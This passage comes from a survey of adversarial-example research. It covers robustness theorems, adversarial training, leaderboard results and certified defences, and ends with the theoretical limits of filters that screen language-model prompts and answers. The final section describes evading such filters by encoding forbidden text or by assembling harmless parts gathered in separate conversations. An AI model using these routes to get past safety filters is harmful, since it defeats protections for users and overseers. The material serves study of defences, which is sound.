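One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution increases. But most of the shrinkage isn't specific to any class. A box around the whole seed collection has a λ of 0.43 at the smallest size and 2.31 at the largest, so the box for a typical class is small mainly because seed photographs as a whole take up little of the cube.

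Values like these make the cube theorem useless. By the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, the share of safe images is at most U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class. A class that fits into a box of volume exp(−λn) must have a density of at least exp(λn) somewhere. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing until πε² exceeds λn, or

ε > √(λn/π).

For seed images at 32×32 pixels, λ is 0.80 and n is 3,072, which gives √(0.80 × 3,072/π) ≈ 28, or about half the cube's diagonal. An attacker who can change an image by that distance could replace any image with a plain grey square, because the grey square is the centre of the cube and no point is further from it than half the diagonal.

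The estimates of λ are rough. A 96×96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions, and a box in that many dimensions has zero volume unless it is drawn around more than 27,648 images. The seed collection has only 300 per class, so the researchers made about 100 altered versions of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true class. Photographs of other seeds might well fall outside the box, and with barely more images than dimensions, the box tends to be too thin in its narrowest directions. Both problems make the classes look more localised than they are. On the other hand, a closer-fitting shape would have less volume than a box. The cube theorem would be useful for real images only if the estimates were far too high. At 32×32 pixels, even a λ of 0.01 would raise the threshold to about 3,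 which is larger than most successful attacks on small images.

The positive theorem requires well-separated classes as well as localisation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this separation generally intractable to check for real images.

### Do larger images make attacks easier?

The theorems don't settle the matter for such data, so the same researchers ran experiments. They trained 192 networks, using four designs, four kinds of training or defence, four image sizes from 64×64 to 400×400, and the three collections. One of the defences was adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Two others compressed or denoised each image before the network classified it. For each network, they looked for the smallest change that fooled it on each image it had classified correctly, and recorded the size of change that was enough to fool it on 90% of those images.

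The table gives the results for the most robust network at each size. The change per value is the root mean square over all the numbers in the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The total is the ℓ2 distance, calculated from the same figures.

| | Change per value, 64×64 | Change per value, 400×400 | Total, 64×64 | Total, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
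| Generated pictures | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.93 | 1.3 |

The change per value fell in every collection, so the alterations became harder to see as the images grew. For food images, it fell with each increase in size for all 16 combinations of design and defence. The cube theorem can't explain this. For seed images at 64×64 pixels, its guarantee starts only when the size of the change, ε, reaches about 84, but a change of 2.9 was enough to fool the classifier.

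The total distance rose, however. If the images had filled the cube evenly, the distance needed would have stayed about the same at every image size, and the mean squared change per value would have fallen 39-fold as the number of dimensions rose 39-fold. Instead, it fell between 6-fold and 22-fold.

The number of dimensions doesn't force the increase in vulnerability either. A classifier for large images could average blocks of pixels to shrink the image to 64×64, then use the small-image network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would have to change the pixels at least as much, on average, as when attacking the small-image network directly. The classifier would lose some accuracy, because the small-image networks were generally less accurate on unaltered pictures. The networks trained on large images presumably gained accuracy from fine detail, which an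 attacker can alter with small changes to the pixels.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. They proved that on the cube, the extra change needed to force a chosen answer becomes negligible as n grows, provided that each label keeps at least a fixed share of the volume and the density of each class stays bounded. Real classes break the second condition, but targeted attacks were still not much harder. On the seed images, targeted attacks needed a total change about 1.95 times as large as untargeted attacks did at 64×64 pixels and 1.5 times as large at 400×400. For generated pictures, the ratio fell from about 1.9 at 64×64 to 1.5 at 128×128, but was near 2 again at 400×400. The researchers leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of neural networks is the main cause of the trend.

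### Why do networks fail on localised data?

A network trained in the ordinary way also assigns its labels to images outside the small sets where the classes lie. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the size of the region that a network confidently assigns to each class. They started from random static, followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident of the chosen class, and counted the directions in which the resulting images varied substantially. The count was about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class and about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary network's images. Most of the network's images still looked like static to people.

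Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller counts, down to about 250. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires shrinking these regions. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the method partly produces it. If a tiny change to static is enough to make a network classify it as a cat, the altered images stay about as varied as the original static, and the count is high. The count therefore largely measures how easy it is to change the network's answer. It does show that networks don't use the localisation of the data, but it doesn't explain why.

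Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain many patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. They defined a feature as a function that turns an image x into a number f(x). With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image.

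They tested the idea by training a network on fragile features alone. They picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that class, and labelled it accordingly. To a person, the photographs simply look mislabelled. A network trained only on these images scored 63.3% on ordinary test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they used the same wrong class for every image of a given class, so the visible shapes were consistently paired with the wrong label. A network trained on those images still scored 43.7%. It must have learned something from the small alterations that also holds for real photographs. This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn the same fragile features.

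But some adversarial examples don't work this way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got similar results. They then used adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other copies of the network, and training on those gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. Small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes returned 86% of these examples to their original label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one.

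Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs". To measure how common they are, they trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and checked how much each successful attack moved the copies' combined answer. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 64% of successful attacks moved it by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, which suggests that those attacks exploited a quirk of one network. At the standard budget of 8/255, only 0.2% did. The fragile-feature account fits most attacks at the standard budget, at least for attacks that follow the gradient on these networks.

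It is less clear that the fault lies in the data. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' version, the network's robust accuracy at a budget of 3/255 was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a normally trained network. At 8/255 it was only 2.0%, while adversarial training reached 61.6%. Their measurements suggest that the new network had learned fragile features from the supposedly robust images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests this may be because many fragile features are small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if fragile features were as useful as natural ones, they should also help in other kinds of training, such as learning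 from unlabelled images, but it found them of little use there.

Superposition lets a network represent more features than a layer has dimensions by having features share them. Suppose a layer has to record the evidence for four classes, a₁ to a₄, in just two numbers, a₁ − a₃ and a₂ − a₄. The network uses the first number as the score for class 1 and the second as the score for class 2, and uses the same numbers with their signs reversed for classes 3 and 4. If the evidence is (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), classes 1 and 2 score 0.6 and 0.5, and the network correctly answers 1. An attacker who adds 0.2 to the evidence for class 3 lowers the score of class 1 to 0.4, so the answer becomes 2 even though class 1 still has the most evidence. Such interference is rare in normal use if few features are active at once, but an attacker can cause it deliberately.

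*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small networks with a similar task. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from how the features overlapped. The share of attacks that also worked on other networks ranged from 5% to 98%, and was higher when the training data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

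The effect is harder to establish in image networks. When Stevinson and colleagues forced the ten CIFAR-10 classes through a layer with two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the pattern of an attack well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The two-dimensional network also classified poorly, with 59% accuracy compared with 89%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

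Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, they found that more superposition made attacks more damaging and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they found only indirect evidence that adversarial training reduced superposition. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activity with a short list of features, and it was more accurate on robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. They could not test their claim directly because they had no way to change superposition in the real network and measure the effect on robustness.

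Classifiers may be fragile because they have too little training data, as a robust rule may take more examples to learn. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, for certain Gaussian data, robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. They also note that adding synthetic images to the training set makes networks more robust. On the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, more data eliminated adversarial examples for the quadratic network, but not for the deeper networks. And if Ilyas and colleagues are right that fragile features really predict the label, more photographs of the same kind won't teach an ordinary network to ignore them.

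**Computing time.** Even if a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, finding it could take too long. Pal and colleagues mention proofs that finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard, which is compatible with their own existence theorem. Hardness proofs usually depend on specially constructed tasks, so recognising photographs robustly may not be as hard. Adversarial training finds partly robust networks with a practical amount of computing, so at least some of the robustness that ordinary training misses is achievable.

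These explanations are compatible. A feature may be fragile because it shares dimensions with others, and a network may rely on it because it has seen too few examples to learn a better one. The evidence is strongest for the fragile-features explanation, since researchers have trained working classifiers on those features alone. It is weakest for computational difficulty, for which there is little evidence about images.

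### Does human vision prove that robustness is possible?

People seem able to classify attacked photographs that fool networks. Pal and colleagues describe human accuracy on such photographs as "very good (albeit imperfect)" and treat it as a sign that a robust classifier for natural images exists. If one does, their first theorem implies that natural images are localised, which fits the measurements of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

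Comparing people with networks on these attacks isn't fair, because the attackers designed their changes to fool networks. Salvatore and colleagues take this into account and claim only that changes made to fool networks don't work on people. A white-box attacker can compute a network's gradient, but nobody can do this for a person's visual system. Human vision has been tested only against transferred attacks, and researchers would not consider a network robust if it had passed only that test.

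The error-region definition is also somewhat circular when applied to human vision, because human judgement usually decides a photograph's true label. If a small change made everybody see a dog as a cat, the true label would change too, so it wouldn't be a mistake under this definition. Human vision could fail only under the other definitions, or when one person disagreed with the rest.

The argument still has some force. People recognise objects despite noise, blur, compression and the alterations that fool networks, so an altered picture still contains the information needed to classify it correctly. A classifier that used this information would resist at least these attacks. But it doesn't follow that any known method could train a network to use it from labelled photographs.

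### What does "no classifier is fully robust" mean?

Whether it is true that no classifier is fully robust depends on the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs are standard Gaussian in thousands of dimensions and a classifier has a 1% error rate, almost every input is close, relative to the size of the inputs, to one it misclassifies. The claim is false for classes that are localised and completely separated, because some classifier can then withstand every attack within the budget. Photographs appear to be localised, but nobody has managed to check whether their classes are completely separated.

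The claim that no classifier is fully robust holds up well for networks that people have trained. All 192 networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied could be made to misclassify 90% of the images they had classified correctly, mostly with changes too small to notice. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined had a robust accuracy of only 71% at the standard perturbation budget. Better training could improve these figures, and no theorem about photographs rules that out.

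Even where a robust classifier exists, it may not be fully robust. If the classes overlap slightly, the classifier of Pal and colleagues may fail on an average share δ + γ of inputs drawn at random. An attacker who can choose which picture to start from, as well as how to alter it, can search for the inputs on which the classifier fails.

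## How much robustness can be trained or guaranteed?

No theorem rules out a robust classifier for photographs, but ordinary training doesn't come close to producing one. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked a small CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.4% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 49% with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 and to zero with 4/255. Training on attacked images has raised the best accuracy at 8/255 to about 75%. Other methods can prove that no attack will succeed, but only within a short distance of the original image.

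### How does adversarial training work?

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to reduce its average loss on the training examples. The loss, L, is a number that is low when the network confidently gives the right label and high when it confidently gives a wrong one. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all changes δ of size at most ε ].

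This problem has two levels. At the inner level, the attacker finds the change δ to the input x that does the most damage, given the true label y. At the outer level, the designer chooses parameters that keep this damage small.

The inner problem has an exact solution when the classifier is linear. The three-pixel classifier labels an image "stripe" when its score is above 0.1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 can lower the score by up to 0.12, so a striped image is safe only if it scores above 0.22. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that separate the classes by more than the attacker can move the score.

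No such formula exists for a deep network, so the training program has to run an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical recipe for CIFAR-10. The program starts from a random change within the budget. At each of ten steps, it computes the gradient of the loss, moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any value more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. It then updates the network on the altered images. The attack is known as projected gradient descent, or PGD.

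Training against a one-step attack takes much less computation but can fail badly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with the simplest one-step attack had 61.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 0% at 10/255. Accuracy on ordinary images stays high during the collapse, so a developer who tests only with weak attacks could miss it. The paper's improved one-step method avoids the collapse, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 still depended on the attack used to test it, with 51.3% against a 50-step attack and 42.4% against AutoAttack.

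### What does it cost?

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole training run. They reduced the computation by training mostly on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In one comparison, shrinking the images cut computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final stage on full-size images, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

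Adversarial training also needs many images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, most of them made by an image generator. Even with generated images, robustness carries over poorly to new photographs. One leading network that Amini and colleagues examined withstood a strong attack on 93% of its training photographs but only 74% of its test photographs. Its accuracy without an attack fell much less, from 99% to 93%.

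Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* compared them with ordinarily trained networks of the same design, where published figures existed, and found them on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 99.5% of unaltered images and the most robust one on 93.6%, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Some loss is to be expected if, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, fragile features help to predict the label, because a robust network has to give them up.

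The loss in ordinary accuracy may not be a fixed amount, though. Wang and colleagues' largest network, which has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion images from the web, reaches 83.9% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.8% for the most robust ImageNet network on the RobustBench leaderboard and 91.0% for the best ordinary classifier.

### How robust are the best classifiers?

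The first four rows of the table show the leading models on RobustBench, and the last shows the network from Wang and colleagues, who used the same attack and budget. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% |
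| ImageNet (leaderboard) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet (Wang and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 71.0% | 83.9% |

The ImageNet score isn't directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 score because the ImageNet budget is half as large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from 71.1% in 2023 to 73.7% in 2024, and Amini and colleagues added another 1.6 points later that year. When VanillaBench appeared in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was still from 2024.

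Amini and colleagues hold all four leaderboard records with a method that modifies a network after adversarial training. They measure the average and standard deviation of each internal channel over the training images. When a value is within a set fraction of the standard deviation from its channel's average, the modified network replaces it with the average. The idea is that these small fluctuations carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

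This also flattens the gradient, which can inflate scores through gradient masking. Amini and colleagues acknowledged the masking and tested for it on a small network. Against an attack that uses no gradients, the modification improved accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids changes the modification would block. At the same setting, the unmodified network scored 51.6%, while the modified network scored 53.9% against an ordinary 50-step attack and 53.6% against the adaptive one. Most of the gain on the small network therefore seems real. They didn't report the adaptive attack on the record-holding networks, but even if the whole gain on CIFAR-10 came from masking, the unmodified network still scored 73.7%.

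### Is there a ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger networks and more data could raise the CIFAR-10 score. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, then fitted the loss with a formula that, for generated images of perfect quality, is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. Converted to accuracy, E corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% at the 8/255 budget. Getting there would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹.

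Such a long extrapolation deserves caution, and it assumes that the training method and the type of network don't improve. But the formula did predict the results of training runs that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. They also found a possible reason for the ceiling in the attacked images. Three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%.

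The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few of the judges (the three people and GPT-4) could recognise the original class. Some had become ambiguous. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, as when a horse looked like another animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

RobustBench uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it marks an answer wrong if it differs from the original picture's label. A network that labels the altered horse as what everybody now sees is marked wrong, although its answer would be correct under the error-region definition. Part of the ceiling therefore comes from a flaw in the test. The result also weakens the contrast between people and networks, since changes computed to fool a network also fooled people, but only three people took part, all from the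 research team. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes computed on robust networks fooled people more easily than changes computed on ordinary ones.

The forecast that robustness would take an astronomical amount of computation may not apply to other tasks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes adversarial training of language models as spam classifiers until a strong attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The computation needed grew with model size N as N^0.60. This was slower than the growth in computation for the original training, so as a share of that computation it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This goal is easier than resisting AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, because it involves one attack with a fixed number of steps. No model reached the goal after training against a weaker attack.

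Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that for classifiers with two labels, robust learning needs no more examples in the worst case than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. They measure a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. If some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, a number of examples proportional to d/e is enough to bring the robust error rate down to e with any fixed level of confidence.

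The method trains many classifiers, each on a random half of the examples, and takes a majority vote. Each classifier must be correct on every permitted change to its training examples. Each example is then left out in turn, and q is the number of left-out examples for which the vote fails on some altered version.

1. For each of these q examples, at least half of the classifiers that never saw it are wrong on its altered version. Hence a substantial share of all the classifiers must be wrong on at least q/5 of them.
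2. A classifier that saw an example can't be wrong on it. One that is wrong on r examples must have missed all r, which happens for only one random half in 2^r.
3. A family with VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of different patterns of mistakes, too few to make up for the rarity in step 2 when q is large.

The calculation gives q ≤ 60d, however many examples there are. With d = 10 and 100,000 examples, the vote fails on at most 600 of them, so the expected robust error rate is at most 0.6%.

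This theorem is compatible with the proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more data for certain Gaussian inputs, because a particular distribution can be easy for ordinary learning and harder for robust learning without exceeding the general worst case. The theorem doesn't establish how robust the best classifier in the family is, so it doesn't change the 90% ceiling. It also assumes that training finds the worst possible changes, which a ten-step attack only approximates. Still, it suggests that robust training doesn't have to produce the wide gap between results on training and test photographs, and that better training methods might narrow it.

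### What can be guaranteed?

A robust accuracy of 75% could still fall if somebody finds a better attack. A certificate removes this doubt for a particular input by giving a certified radius, a distance from the input within which the classifier's answer provably stays the same.

The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. RobustBench gives work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) as its example of a defence with concrete provable guarantees. Their procedure has four steps:

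1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of each copy.
2. Classify all the copies and return the most common answer.
3. From the counts, calculate a cautious lower estimate, p, of the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer.
4. If p is above one half, certify the ℓ2 radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, decline to certify.

As before, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. To see where the formula comes from, suppose that noisy copies of a photograph get the answer "bus" with probability p. An attacker who moves the photograph by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The probability of "bus" drops the most if the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move (this is a case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics). The photograph then lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary,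 and after the move the probability of "bus" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Any other boundary leaves the attacker worse off. The formula is exact for two classes when only p is known, and it remains valid for more classes if the other labels are treated as one class.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. If an attacker moves the photograph by 1.0, at least Φ(2.33 − 2), or 63%, of noisy copies still get the answer "bus", so the majority answer stays the same. At 1.2, the guaranteed share falls to 47%, so the answer might change.

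The certificate holds only with a stated confidence, because p is estimated from a sample. Suppose the designer wants 99.9% confidence and every noisy copy gets the same answer. With σ = 0.5, 100 copies then certify a radius of 0.75, 1,000 certify 1.23, and 100,000 certify 1.91. The classifier has to run once for every copy, so certifying a large radius takes a lot of computation.

Adding more noise does not necessarily increase the certified radius, because noise also hides the picture. Doubling σ to 1 would double the radius if p stayed at 0.99, but if p dropped to 0.80, the radius would be only 0.84, less than the 1.16 certified at σ = 0.5. Even at σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, or 24 times the certified radius. The classifier therefore has to recognise objects through much more disturbance than the attack it is meant to resist, so designers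 usually train it on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

Another approach is to limit how fast a network's scores can change. If moving the input by a distance t changes each score by at most K·t, the top score's lead over any other shrinks by at most 2K·t, so a lead of m certifies a radius of m/(2K). This guarantee is certain and needs no sampling, but limiting K restricts what the network can learn. *LipShiFT* (2025), which is built this way, classified 71.8% of small images correctly, and 65.0% under AutoAttack at a budget of 36/255, or 0.14. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that provable defences have historically been hard to extend to powerful networks and large datasets.

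Neither kind of certificate shows that the classifier's answer is right. A classifier can mislabel a photograph and still be certified to give the same wrong label to every image within the radius.

A certificate for one distance measure may also be weak under another. The standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16 doesn't cover it. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to about 6.1.

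Many changes that people would consider minor also lie outside a radius of 1.16. Turning one pixel from black to white in a colour image changes it by a distance of √3, or 1.73. Adding a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to a black background alters 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but the distance is 8.7. If an image contains one sharp black-and-white edge from top to bottom, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes it by 9.8, and rotating it by a few degrees can have a similar effect. Even the radius of 1.91, which took 100,000 copies to certify, would cover only the single-pixel change.

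### Are small pixel changes a toy problem?

Critics can point out that real attackers have no reason to stay within 8/255. They can crop or rotate a picture, put a sticker on an object, or use a different picture altogether. The usual reply is that a defence that can't cope with tiny changes can't be considered robust more broadly. Bartoldson and colleagues worry about much larger models because even a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 lacks a strong defence.

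The reply is sound when the attacker could also make the small changes. Somebody who uploads an image to a content filter controls every pixel, so a filter that fails at 8/255 also fails against this attacker, who has a wider choice of changes. The reply is less convincing when the attacker controls only some of the pixels. Somebody who puts a sticker on a road sign can't change the other pixels that a car's camera records. A classifier designed to ignore stickers might work well against this attacker even if it failed the standard test.

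Training on small changes also appears to help against other kinds. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it still had a robust accuracy of 70.4% at an ℓ2 distance of 2. Its robust accuracy was 46.7% against an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of all the pixel changes (here to 75). *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks and found that adversarial training usually improved resistance to random noise as well. Training designed for random noise preserved more ordinary accuracy but gave less protection against deliberate attacks.

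Zhang and colleagues argue that the chance of failure under random changes is often the more practical measure, since many applications can tolerate a small risk. That makes sense for camera noise, but an attacker looks for the rare failures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) has the same limitation. It reports that "attack success" falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, but this is an average over random perturbations, geometric masks, ordinary image corruptions and similar tests. Better results on these tests aren't evidence that larger models withstand someone who searches for the worst change.

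The better criticism of a pixel budget is that distance is a poor measure of how much a picture has changed. A budget of 8/255 is large enough to turn some CIFAR-10 animals into others, yet too small to change a single pixel from black to white. The mismatch is worse for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and rewording it completely can preserve the meaning.

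## Do similar limits hold for filters that judge text?

A filter on a language model is also a classifier. It reads the user's request (the prompt), the model's answer or both, and allows or blocks the text. The proofs about spheres and cubes hardly apply to these filters, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. The main theoretical limits on text filters come from computability theory, which studies what programs can compute at all, and from cryptography, which deals with what they can compute in a limited time.

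### What changes when the input is text?

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out that nobody can do this to a sentence, because readers notice any altered letter or word.

Researchers can still measure the distance between messages by counting changed words, and the concentration theorem for lists of independent features covers this measure. Its formula implies that if a filter misjudges 1% of 100-word messages, 99% of such messages are within about 30 word changes of an error. But replacing 30 of 100 words can often change a message's meaning. The theorem also assumes that words are independent, and in real messages they aren't.

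Counting words is a poor guide to meaning. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) notes that most research on attacking language models either got correct labels automatically or used small changes that the researchers assumed would not change the label.

The bigger difference is that someone who wants forbidden information has no original message to stay close to. They can use any wording, language or story, as long as the answer contains the information. Two of the three definitions of a successful attack compare the altered input with an original, so only the error-region definition still applies. Under that definition, an attack succeeds if the filter passes a text it should have blocked, which requires a true label for every possible text.

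### Can a program work out what a text will do?

For some rules, no program can label every text correctly. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that language models write computer programs, some of which a provider may want to block as malware. A question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Rice's theorem (1953) states that whether a program's behavior has a given property is undecidable, unless all programs have the property or none do.

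Suppose a program carries out a long calculation and deletes the user's files when the calculation ends. The program is harmful only if the calculation ends. A filter that judged every such program correctly could therefore determine whether any given calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The theorem covers every algorithm, so the limit still applies if the filter is larger, as capable as the model, or able to read the prompt as well as the answer.

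*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything else exists if and only if the rule for what is forbidden is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, adding those texts to a list of exceptions would produce a perfect filter, which can't exist.

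This theorem doesn't apply to real systems because their answers have a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10 to the power 4,699 possible answers of 1,000 tokens. A table with the right verdict for each would be a perfect filter. Nobody could build that table, but the theorem doesn't rule out a more compact filter that gives the same verdicts. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited. They cite the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that judging programs is hard in practice too. That is reasonable, but the evidence comes from experience rather than from the theorem.

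A filter can misjudge infinitely many answers and still rarely make a mistake. For any distribution of answers, some finite list covers at least 99.9% of the probability. A filter that passes only the permitted answers on that list never lets a forbidden one through, and it wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of answers. Amer and colleagues use this argument to show that undecidability sets no minimum for the average error rate, although no single algorithm can produce such a filter from every list. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues concede in *Position* (2024), a revised version of their paper, that attackers may not be able to find or exploit the undecidable cases reliably.

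Some useful rules are decidable, such as "never output these strings". A filter can enforce that rule perfectly by searching each answer for the strings. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a filter with a fixed set of secret values, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. But the rule is narrower than "never reveal the secret", because an answer could convey a secret without spelling it out.

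If the harm comes from what a program does, a system can also monitor the program as it runs. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that observes every action and can stop it enforces a ban on listed actions exactly. In the example above, the monitor would let the calculation run for any length of time and block the deletion. Such a monitor doesn't help when the harm comes from information that a person reads.

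NIST, the US standards institute, has announced a related proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive prompt. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. NIST recommends continuous monitoring and updating. Updates can repair known failures, but the proof still applies to the updated guardrails because they remain fixed until the next update.

### Can harmless answers hide or add up to something harmful?

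Glukhov and colleagues make another argument, which does cover answers of limited length. A forbidden text is still forbidden if the model encodes it in a way the user can reverse. If the model can apply any reversible code and the filter reads only the answer, any innocent-looking answer might be an encoded forbidden text, so the filter would have to block every answer or none.

This treats a mere possibility as grounds for blocking. In principle, a code exists that turns a particular forbidden text into an ordinary recipe, but a user would generally have to know the forbidden text already to choose that code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would need codes that don't depend on such knowledge, and text in those codes often looks odd. A filter that also reads the prompt might find the instructions for the code there, and they concede that their all-or-nothing result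 doesn't apply to such filters.

Their argument about combining answers is harder to get around. An attacker can request harmless parts, which honest people also ask for, in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. Even a filter that correctly judged each prompt and answer in isolation would pass them all. The attacker does have to know how the parts fit together. For example, every letter of the alphabet is a permitted answer, but only someone who already has the forbidden text can put the letters in the right order.

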